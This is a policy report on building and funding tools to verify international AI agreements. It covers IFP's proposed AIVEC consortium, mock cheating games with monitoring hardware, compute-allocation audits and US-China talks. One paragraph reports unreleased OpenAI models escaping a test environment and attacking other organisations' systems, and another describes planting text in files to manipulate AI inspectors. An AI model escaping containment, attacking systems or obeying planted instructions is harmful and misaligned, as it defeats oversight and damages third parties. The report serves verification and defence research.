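Other laboratory activity involves AI but not verification. The April conference programme of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS, 2026) lists Patricia Falcone, a Livermore associate director, on a panel about preventing people from using AI to acquire nuclear and biological weapons. Sandia News' *AI and Computing* describes a model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together while each kept its own data private. Two governments might want a similar arrangement, but these three laboratories all work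 for the US government.

Sandia, which has a budget of about $5 billion a year, runs a centre for detecting counterfeit microelectronics, according to AFCEA's *Sandia Leans Into Artificial Intelligence*. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement could use such a centre to check a prototype network tap or guarantee processor for hidden changes.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya asks veterans of arms control and treaty verification to join the people building AI verification devices. About 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley that the Future of Life Institute initiated. Cankaya lists independent researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits among them, but mentions no government laboratory. Cankaya also describes the community working on AI treaty verification in China as essentially nonexistent, which would make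 it difficult to start the kind of joint development that Los Alamos recommends.

The laboratories still do warhead verification, and *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* reports that the US government funds several programmes to prepare technical experts for future arms control. Some of this work starts with the laboratories' own discretionary research money. Sandia National Laboratories' *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* describes a method that Marleau's team developed with this money, and Sandia plans follow-on measurements at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. A laboratory director could use the same money for a small project on AI hardware without waiting for Congress to create a programme.

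## The Institute for Progress plan for a verification consortium

No American organisation is responsible for having verification devices ready when a government wants them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed creating one in August 2026, in the most detailed public plan for spending on this work.

### The letter behind the plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do the research that leads to better AI systems. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories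 wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

Earlier that month, unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), staff turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The laboratories therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at once, and a way to verify compliance.

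The letter did not specify any tools. Nine days later, when it had more than 1,300 signatures, IFP published a response by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Its seven authors include Tim Fist and Tao Burga, who also worked on the CNAS reports. The response found some evidence that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but described the claims about risk and the value of pacing as resting more on qualitative arguments.

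Under IFP's definition of pacing, the government and companies would agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Six of the 23 recommendations concern verification.

IFP thinks the United States could already enforce such limits at home by threatening legal action, but a domestic rule might handicap American companies against Chinese ones. With today's tools, an international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or closed data centres. More precise tools would let governments restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

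The four technologies IFP lists are meters on data centres, security features in chips, recomputed samples of work and "AI inspectors". An AI inspector is a trusted AI system that reads a rival's sensitive files, reports only whether the rival broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. Inspectors could check rules that power meters can't, such as a ban on certain experiments. But the inspected party could plant text in its files to manipulate the inspector. IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defences, and would use AI inspectors only alongside other methods.

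### A consortium led by government and industry

IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) together with industry. AIVEC would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, then plan the research backwards from those dates. It would give grants to engineering teams, arrange access to hardware, run competitions and advise American diplomats on which agreements the technology could support.

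Philanthropists could set up the consortium without the government, but IFP gives three reasons to involve it. Leading AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government brings them together. Officials know which agreements they might want to negotiate. Government participation would make the technology look viable from the start. IFP concedes that foreign governments might trust the result less, but considers speed more important than international support at this stage.

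AIVEC's industrial members would include some of the chip and data-centre companies that were missing from the 2024 and 2025 grant rounds. The industrial members would also help define the verification goals, and might prefer goals that their existing products already meet.

### Hardware that researchers may break

According to IFP, one leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. A single rack would have used nearly three quarters of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million FlexHEG round.

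AIVEC would ask AI and cloud companies to donate hardware for testbeds that teams from government, companies and non-profits could use. Researchers could install devices, tamper with them and try to break them. The testbeds would suit the university laboratories that need to open a server.

Verification engineers already work at a small scale on borrowed or donated equipment. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Its co-founder Tom Milton and RAND's Mauricio Baker commented on a draft of IFP's report. Both know what the engineers lack, though firms like Amodo would be among the first to benefit from free testbeds and grants.

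### Small prizes

AIVEC would start with competitions in which the organisers publish a problem with a clear test of success and pay whoever solves it. A 2010 law lets American agencies run such competitions with private money and have a non-profit administer them.

One candidate for a prize is identifying a workload from power, temperature and other readings. IFP suspects this is easy when nobody is hiding anything, so the prizes should reward methods that resist tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp's results with disguised workloads support this view.

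The other candidate is faster cryptographic proof of AI computations. IFP's precedent is ZPrize, an industry-funded contest that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speed improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. If a contest improved FlashProve's efficiency by the same average factors, its overhead would fall from 72 times ordinary GPU processing to between 6 and 31 times. That would make it practical to prove larger samples of computations, but the overhead would still be too high to prove all of them.

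Prizes cost the sponsor little if nobody succeeds, but contestants risk losing the money they spend, which is hard on a small firm that depends on grants. Contestants building enclosures would also need expensive hardware, which IFP's second type of competition would provide.

### One mock agreement, played out

In the "adversarial grand challenge", AIVEC would first ask governments and AI companies which agreements they might want. National AI institutes, companies and others would then propose verification systems. Before choosing the teams, judges would look for weaknesses that a contest might never reveal, such as an employee a rival could blackmail. Each chosen team would get a research budget and a cluster that draws less than 1 megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, and prizes would go to those that cheat undetected or prove that another team cheated.

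One of IFP's examples is an agreement that allows inference but forbids pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. With invented numbers, a round might go like this:

1. Teams A and B sign the agreement. Each has 64 GPUs and declares that all of them answer users' questions with a named open-weight model.
2. A lets B install a network tap and power meters on its cluster. B also gets a trusted server on which it can rerun a sample of A's logged answers.
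3. A secretly uses three of its GPUs, about 5% of the cluster, to train a small model. The other 61 do the declared work.
4. B's rerun samples all match, because A has logged only genuine answers. But the meters show about 5% more computing than the answers account for.
5. B's estimate of the power each answer needs could be wrong by 10%, so B cannot tell whether A is cheating. A wins the round.
6. B spends a week measuring exactly how much power the declared model uses and cuts its error to 2%. In the next round B can prove the violation, so A tries again with a single GPU.

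Treaty designers would learn from repeated rounds how small a diversion a given set of devices can reliably catch, which nobody has yet measured. The percentage diverted matters more than the size of the test cluster. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden 5% would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, which is above the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

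Mock rounds could also expose badly written rules. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its better answers, consists largely of inference with occasional changes to the weights. If an agreement forbade only pre-training, A could use reinforcement learning to improve its model without breaking the rules or hiding the work.

The organisers would have to design the scoring carefully. If a correct accusation wins money and a false one carries no penalty, every team's best strategy would be to accuse every rival in every round. A fine for false accusations would fix this and mimic the diplomatic damage from a mistaken charge under a real treaty.

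The cost would depend largely on the size of the clusters. Eight-GPU servers with Nvidia's B200 chips draw roughly 14 kilowatts each, so 1 megawatt could run about 560 GPUs. At $40,000 per GPU, a cluster of that size would cost about $22 million. Hardware for six teams would cost about $134 million with clusters of that size, or about $15 million with 64 GPUs per team.

IFP proposes using real hardware and giving teams real incentives to cheat because verification developers, like software developers, have to keep repairing weaknesses that attackers find. It does not expect the teams to match the skill of a state intelligence service. The game also would not test the search for secret data centres, since every team knows where its rival's cluster is. IFP leaves that search to intelligence agencies, which would use satellites, informants, intercepted communications and chip sales records.

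Some of IFP's other examples would be harder to check. One would permit reinforcement learning only if it makes a model safer, which IFP admits may be impossible to verify. An inference-only agreement is technically easier to verify than one that allows limited training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into it. A contest could avoid that by including both kinds of rule from the start.

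### A whole data centre and federal research

Devices that work separately may interfere with each other or slow down the servers when combined. AIVEC would therefore build a pilot data centre in which every workload is verifiable, which would probably take several attempts, and publish a complete design. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. This would address the same gap as Longview's idea of a FlexHEG institute.

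IFP does not estimate what the consortium would cost. The nearest figures are RAND's estimates for a data centre that protects model weights against theft by states, which are $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a large version. IFP wants that kind of data centre too, but in a separate building, because verification equipment could give thieves new ways in. Buyers who want one set of devices to both secure their models and satisfy inspectors may have to compromise on one of the two.

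IFP also wants DARPA to pay for complete prototypes, separately from AI Forge, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund the underlying science. The NSF could do this through its X-Labs programme, which supports organisations working on problems too costly for individual university laboratories. The NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion to the programme over ten years, so Congress would not need to provide new money, but verification would have to compete with other fields for a share.

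### Disclosures that auditors could check first

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed a first step that could start before any of this hardware exists. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, posted on 10 November, Lifland (2026) suggests that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The companies could then prove that they were keeping to a limit, such as using at most 10% of their computing power for AI research.

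Suppose a company with 200,000 accelerators reports using 20,000 for AI research, 30,000 for safety and 150,000 to serve customers. It would meet the 10% limit. But if 10,000 of the accelerators listed under customers ran the company's own research, the true share would be 15%. If the company had also rented 50,000 accelerators abroad without reporting them, and used them for research, the share would be 32%. Auditors would therefore have to check how the declared accelerators are used and whether the company is using any others.

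Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing short of switching the chips off needs both checks. For example, if companies had to wait before using a new model internally, a company could evade the rule by running the model on accelerators the auditors don't know about, or by doing its research through the service it sells to customers.

Limits on large training runs alone would not satisfy Lifland, because researchers would keep finding better methods in small experiments during the delay. Once the company could train again, it might advance suddenly, or a rival might steal the methods first. Shavit's random chip inspections would also be least likely to catch small experiments. An auditor with access to a company's job records could find them much more easily, provided the company hasn't falsified the records.

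Auditors could begin with hardware invoices, electricity bills, customers' payments and staff interviews. One of Lifland's categories would require people more than devices, because training a model to be safer and training it to be more capable can be the same computation. No sensor can tell them apart, so an auditor would have to read the project's plans and talk to the researchers. Hardware would matter more for detecting falsified records, and for an agreement with a country whose auditors and courts the other party doesn't trust.

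Lifland describes the group's confidence as medium. Unlike IFP, it wants companies to start pacing as soon as possible.

A recent agreement shows what access auditors might get. On 16 November OpenAI signed up four outside organisations to assess its safety work, including Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger argues the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments cover model behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, so someone would still have to commission an audit of its computing power.

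The auditors' independence is another difficulty. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using $400,000 worth of AI tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI paid for. California has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could set standards for who may audit, but someone would still have to pay the auditors.

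### What happened by December 2026

Searches for AIVEC found no sign that it existed by early December, and two news searches found no company pledge to fund verification. The searches did not separately cover bills, DARPA or NSF awards, or philanthropic grants, so they may have missed some funding.

NIST, the government standards agency that includes CAISI, runs a similarly named AI Consortium, whose members work on measuring and testing AI. One of its groups covers "verification", but in the engineering sense of checking that a system meets its design requirements.

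CAISI has become a weaker candidate to lead AIVEC. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, less than an eighth of the $84 million that IFP considers the minimum. An ideal prototyping cluster would cost more than its annual budget. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could politicise its findings, while others expect it to bring more influence and perhaps more money.

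The centre still works with companies. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had developed a test of chemistry risks with the centre. New York State set up its own testing programme in November, with more than 80 scientists. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Neither project checks how anyone uses chips.

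Companies have pledged to donate far more computing power than AIVEC would need. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that on 8 October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, including $1 billion from Nvidia. A $30 million testbed would cost 1.25% of the total. The News' *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the same month Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety of AI agents. However, Nvidia will provide it through cloud companies, and a testbed for enclosures needs servers that researchers can drill into.

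IFP's report describes several bills that would require companies to disclose more. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, developers would report confidentially to the Commerce Department on the risks of their internal use of AI and would have 72 hours to report serious incidents. These reports could include a breakdown of computing power, though IFP doesn't describe the bill as requiring one.

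thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a five-part plan for AI legislation and that OpenAI released data on its models' "perplexity" over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a faster fall could show that progress is speeding up. OpenAI suggested using it to help set the pace of development. Using this measure would not require access to a data centre, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of models and test text.

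### Objections and replies

The government, or a few companies close to it, could take over the consortium. A body that decides what counts as adequate verification could favour large firms that can afford expensive devices, or give officials a permanent view into private data centres. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the economics blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the government could regulate badly. They therefore recommend only preparations that avoid creating a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. This answer is fairly convincing for research, because AIVEC would have no power to impose limits, but less convincing for what comes later, because a regulator could adopt the consortium's standards. The White House's new influence over CAISI also makes the choice of leader riskier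 than it looked in August.

People who oppose slowing AI down may object that verification makes a slowdown more likely. David (in Somerville) expects that it will and considers this an advantage. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they argue that if a serious accident happened first, frightened politicians might choose something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. Cankaya doubts that the ability to verify an agreement would change governments' minds on its own, but thinks it could matter greatly if leaders came to see AI as an extreme risk and had little time. Critics are right that the tools would make a slowdown easier, but IFP's case depends on the claim that they would also make a total shutdown less likely.

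Companies may refuse to take part for fear of revealing secrets. IFP argues that the research should aim for devices that release only a minimal answer, and that working with companies from the start is the best way to achieve this. The grand challenge also helps, because teams would defend clusters built for the contest, which would hold no commercial models or customer data.

Allocation disclosures raise a harder version of this problem, since the split between research and customers is commercially sensitive. Lifland would prefer to make the figures public but considers it enough for auditors to verify them. IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish similar figures, arguing that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. The first company to publish would still show its rivals how it uses its most expensive resource, so most would probably wait until the others had to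 publish too.

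## Open, classified or joint development

Engineers who build a verification device for two rival governments must choose how much of their work to disclose. They could publish the design and test results, as the FlexHEG proposal recommends. A state laboratory could build and test the device in secret. The rivals could also design it together, perhaps through a neutral body.

| | Open | Classified | Joint |
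|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the device | Anyone with the skill and equipment | The government that built it | Engineers from each participating government |
| Who learns its weaknesses | Everyone, including attackers | The builder, unless an outsider finds them | The participants, if they tell each other |
| What happens after someone finds a flaw | The finder can publish it, so the makers must respond | The builder can repair it or exploit it | The participants have to agree on a repair |
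| Speed | Five years for the AES cipher | Probably the quickest route to a first device | Months to test existing instruments together, years to design a new one |
| Who pays | A host agency, donors and volunteers | One government | Each government pays its own share |

### The AES contest

In the 1990s the American standards agency NIST needed a new cipher to replace DES, whose keys were too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours. The government had already tried a secret design, the SKIPJACK cipher inside the Clipper chip, and had asked five outside experts to examine the cipher. They saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that their review changed few minds. The experts had reviewed the cipher, but in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a security failure in the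 system around it, through which officials could recover users' keys. SKIPJACK itself looked strong when it became public in 1998.

NIST, where Smid led the work, ran an open contest for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It announced the plan in January 1997 and accepted 15 candidates from ten countries. Within seven months of the first conference, researchers had claimed attacks on five of them. NIST chose five finalists, three of them American, and picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Choosing a Belgian design over three American ones made it hard to accuse the American agency of rigging the contest. NIST published the standard in December 2001.

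NIST had no money to fund outside research for its cryptography contest. The winner got prestige, and the people who attacked the candidates got material for papers. Cryptographers could work without funding from NIST because they needed little more than a computer. Someone testing an enclosure needs a physical copy and may destroy it, so an open hardware contest would need a sponsor.

A flaw in hardware is also harder to repair. Some participants in the AES contest wanted an official runner-up in case the winner failed, but many cryptographers preferred to start again if that happened, since new attacks might defeat the runner-up too. Replacing enclosures on 100,000 accelerators could take years, so a treaty would have more reason to approve two different designs from the start.

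### Secrecy and Crypto AG

Secrecy helps protect enclosures, because an attacker who knows where the sensors are can plan around them. Aarne and Petrie, writing about production oversight, argue however that the main attackers would be the participating governments, which would know the procedures anyway. They conclude that secrecy would mostly exclude independent experts. This is convincing for anything that both governments have to approve, but less so when the attacker is a company or smaller country outside the talks.

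A compromise is to publish the design and keep secret only a detail that differs between units. AES works this way, with a public algorithm and a secret key for each user. The maker of an enclosure could publish how the mesh works but give it a different route in each unit. Researchers who broke an enclosure could warn both governments some months before publishing.

A secret design also forces the other side to rely on the supplier's reputation, and the case of Crypto AG shows that even a supplier from a neutral country can be compromised. The Swiss firm sold encryption machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. According to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020), the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the firm in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages.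 Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that a parliamentary inquiry found Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later benefited from it.

The same problem could affect a neutral body that developed AI verification devices in secret. Its member governments would still need the design, and samples to take apart.

State laboratories nevertheless know attacks that universities don't, so a device that only universities have tested may be weak. NIST faced this difficulty and discussed with the National Security Agency (NSA) what to do if the NSA found a classified weakness in a candidate. NIST might have had to reject the candidate without giving a reason. The agencies found no good solution and were lucky that the problem never arose.

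A verification device would probably create a dilemma for a government that finds a flaw in it. Suppose an American weapons laboratory uses a classified method to open a jointly approved enclosure. Washington could tell Beijing and reveal the method. It could reject the enclosure without explanation, which would look like an excuse to leave the agreement. Or it could say nothing and keep a way to cheat. A Chinese laboratory would have the same choices. A government that means to comply has some reason to get the flaw fixed, because its rival may know about it too, but nobody can verify that motive. If universities publicly tried to break the device, they would avoid the dilemma for any flaw they found, since publishing it would not reveal either government's secrets.

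### Whether the chip matches the design

Anyone can run AES on a computer they choose and compare the output with published examples. A published chip design gives less assurance, because the factory may have made something else. As a partial answer, Aarne and Petrie propose picking about one in a thousand finished devices at random. Testers would feed each one unexpected inputs, check that its tamper response works, and then image the chip to compare it with the design.

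If a factory altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A cheater might need far fewer, since by Shavit's figures 314 H100s could perform a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year. The sample would include at least one of 314 altered devices only 27% of the time.

Aarne and Petrie also want each customer to receive a random selection of devices, which greatly improves these odds. If the cheater is a customer who buys a tenth of the factory's output, the factory would need to alter about 3,140 devices for the cheater to end up with 314. The sample would then have a 96% chance of including at least one altered device. This assumes that neither side can rig the draw, so both should contribute to the random numbers, as in Cankaya's network tap.

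Imaging is the bottleneck. At the speed assumed earlier for a small guarantee processor, a microscope needs almost five days per chip. A million devices would yield a thousand samples, which would keep about 13 microscopes busy for a year. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the samples. If testers imaged one in ten, the chance of detecting a back door that the other tests missed would fall from 96% to 27%.

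Sampling also can't protect against a cheater who needs only one altered device, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to take a powerful model out of the monitored system. To counter that threat, the parties would also need network taps and limits on outgoing data.

### Instruments from both sides

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the best precedent for cooperation between rivals. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two countries had not ratified it because they disagreed about verification. Successive American presidents held that distant instruments couldn't show whether a Soviet test was over the limit. The United States wanted to use Corrtex, a method that measures an explosion with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size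 of the explosion.

In 1987 specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. That December the two governments agreed to let each side measure explosions at the other's test site (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of Corrtex equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *JVE at Nevada Test Site*). Both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one in September. The Nevada test cost $25 million (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this work made ratification possible in 1990.

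The first explosion came eight months after the December agreement, largely because the sides did not have to develop a shared instrument. Each could bring equipment it already trusted, and the experiment showed how well the methods agreed. The Trilateral Initiative, which tried to develop a shared instrument, ended after six years without an agreement.

An AI version could start with a training run whose total computation is known. Suppose an American team trains an open model on 64 GPUs for a week, with each GPU sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3.9 × 10²² operations in total. An American and a Chinese team each estimate that total with their own power meters and get 4.1 × 10²² and 3.6 × 10²². They then repeat the test in China. Both governments would learn how far off such estimates can be, which they need to know before setting a limit. Neither would have to reveal a commercial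 model or rely on the other's meter.

The visitors would still learn something about their host. During the 1988 experiment, Americans saw Soviet explosive yields and geological samples for the first time. Troy Wade, an American official involved in the negotiations, recalled that the presence of Soviet scientists caused tension at the Nevada site (UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004)). A separate small cluster would expose much less than a visit to a company's main data centre. Both governments wanted the 1988 experiment to succeed, so it didn't test how well the instruments would work against a host determined to cheat.

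Designing one device together would take longer. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to first adopt a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology, then develop a permanent one. They think the enclosure is the part that most needs a new joint design, because engineers can't prove mathematically that an enclosure is secure, which they can sometimes do for software. Open projects such as OpenTitan, which designs a security chip, could supply parts of the guarantee processor.

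One proposal is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give each a reason to make them strong. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, since its maker could hide a way to restrict the rival's chips. Another option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, but then the heat must pass through both. With two of the copper walls from the interim FlexHEG report's example, the chip would run at about 104°C, too hot for normal operation.

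### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

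Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Verification was not among these aims. After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, and Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chip-level devices would help little with this promise, because a model may do the same computation whether or not an officer reviews its recommendation.

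In its August report, IFP advised using the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each country would use, and whether the auditors should come from the two governments or a third party. Each country would use the answers in its own development work, so IFP's advice is closer to the 1988 experiment than to a joint design. IFP also wants the national AI institutes in an existing international network to work with China's on verification. An agreement would have to cover the data centres that American and Chinese companies use in other countries.

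The same report recommends that Congress tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more leverage. Tighter controls may make Beijing less willing to talk. During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research said AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

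American specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because the necessary data were lacking. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges that need no binding limits, for example on building test environments that contain a model (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). A joint trial of power meters would fit Sheehan's approach and produce some of the data Lewis said were lacking.

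Senior Chinese and Western researchers have also met unofficially through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their 2024 statement from Venice called for international funds to develop verification methods that protect privacy. Such meetings can establish that experts on both sides want the tools, but Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks matter because they show Beijing's approval.

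China has some of the relevant technology. Its counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module, the chip AICert uses to record software, relies on Chinese encryption algorithms, and the Chinese company Hygon sells server processors with protected environments. DeepSeek's code for repeatable inference would help an inspector rerun declared work. Their makers developed these products for ordinary commercial and security reasons. Cankaya judges that China has almost no community working on AI treaty verification, so few people there are probably adapting them for inspectors.

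### Export controls and clearances

Export rules complicated even the AES contest. NIST could send written descriptions of the candidates abroad, but at first foreigners could receive the software only if they promised to use it personally. The problem went away when people outside the United States wrote their own versions.

Under current US export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California can count as exporting it to China. Published information is generally exempt, which gives open development a practical advantage. A laboratory in Beijing can study a published design for a guarantee processor, but a joint team might need a licence to exchange unpublished details of the accelerator that the processor monitors. A joint team building a network tap or power meter would have fewer difficulties, because it would need to know less about the inside of the chip.

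A joint trial could use Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes as the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Amodo's pilot already runs on H200s, so the two teams could start with similar equipment. But Bessent says China is ordering few of them while it develops its own chips. The trial would therefore also need Chinese accelerators, whose makers may be as reluctant as Nvidia to share details.

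Security clearances restrict people in a similar way. Countries normally reserve them for their own citizens, so American and Chinese engineers could not see each other's classified test results. The 1988 experiment avoided this problem because the two foreign ministers signed an agreement that May letting named teams into sites normally closed to them. An AI trial would need similar permission, specifying which chips, data and rooms each team may see.

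## Where the money and people are, and what goes unfunded

Donors have disclosed less than $5 million for devices meant to verify AI agreements. Investors and governments have put far more into related technology, mostly for buyers willing to trust an American chipmaker.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round makes up most of the disclosed total, with $4.1 million in recommended grants. The Fund warned that some of these might fall through for practical reasons. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part in the round. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists another $500,000 that Jaan Tallinn paid to the company Saturn Data in 2024 for FlexHEG prototypes. This record is second-hand, and the grant does not appear in the Fund's list for the round.

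OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing to companies, announced a $24 million investment round that brought its total funding to $55.5 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that ZeroRISC, whose security technology builds on the open-source OpenTitan design, had raised $10 million.

In the table, "disclosed" means the payer or recipient published the figure, and "reported" means someone else did. "Planned" and "expected" amounts may never have been paid. Countries marked "inferred" are based on the legal form of the company's name.

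| Body | Country | Kind of money | Amount and date | Mechanism | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Britain (inferred) | Donors | $1.23M, 2024 (disclosed) | Network taps, power sensing, recomputation | Pilot under way |
| Earendil | US (inferred) | Donors | $1.34M, 2024 (disclosed) | Protective layers, standards | Unknown |
| TamperSec | US (inferred) | Donors | $0.46M, 2024 (disclosed) | Enclosures | No published test |
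| Four universities, Mila, Center for AI Safety | US, Canada | Donors | $1.07M, 2024 (disclosed) | Mostly not itemised | Laboratory tests at Worcester |
| Jacob Lagerros | Unknown | Donor | $0.1M, 2024 (disclosed) | FlexHEG | Unknown |
| Saturn Data | US (inferred) | Donor | $0.5M, 2024 (reported) | FlexHEG | Unknown |
| Recipients of Longview's call | Unknown | Donors | $2M–$10M, 2025 (expected) | Nvidia retrofits, enclosures, attack tests | Unknown |
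| Policy institutes such as RAND | US, Britain | Partly the same donors | Unknown | Designs and threat models | Published reports |
| Mithril Security | France | Donor | Unknown | Training certificates | Demonstration |
| Lucid Computing | US | Investors | $13M, 2026 (reported) | Location checks, signed receipts | First contracts |
| OPAQUE | US | Investors | $24M, 2026 (disclosed) | Confidential computing | On sale |
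| ZeroRISC | US | Investors | $10M, 2025 (reported) | Open-source chip security | Offered to chipmakers |
| Nvidia | US | Own budget | Unknown | Location checks, attestation | More than 100,000 GPUs |
| Anthropic and partners | US and others | Own budgets | Unknown | Cryptographic proofs | Research prototype |
| ARIA, one track of Scaling Trust | Britain | Public | £2M–£3M for a centre, 2026 (planned) | Tamper-resistant sensors | Call for proposals |
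| OBSIDIA | US | Public, for a stake in the firm | Up to $34M, 2026 (planned) | Detecting malicious components | Letter of intent |
| AIVEC | US | None found | No budget | Several | Proposal |

Most of the investors' and governments' money pays for products with other purposes, so a total for the whole column would be misleading. The $4.1 million round and Tallinn's two separate gifts come to $4.7 million. If Longview spent what it expected to, the total would be between $6.7 million and $14.7 million. That range leaves out the institutes' income, which is unknown and comes partly from the same donors.

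Britain's Digital Security by Design programme is a fair comparison because it also tried to turn a security idea into hardware that industry would use. It spent £70 million of public money, roughly $90 million, to bring the CHERI memory protections to market. That is 6 to 13 times the range above, for one technology that already had a university design.

### How many people work on it

IFP says "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that figure optimistic. It does not explain the counting method or who qualifies.

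The other headcounts measure different things. More than 100 people attended the AViD workshop in May 2026, but many were cryptographers or machine-learning researchers interested in the subject. About 40 people, including some from think tanks, attended the workshop in Berkeley. Lucid has fifteen employees, and some of them rent out computing power or do engineering for clients. The same person could be in all of these counts.

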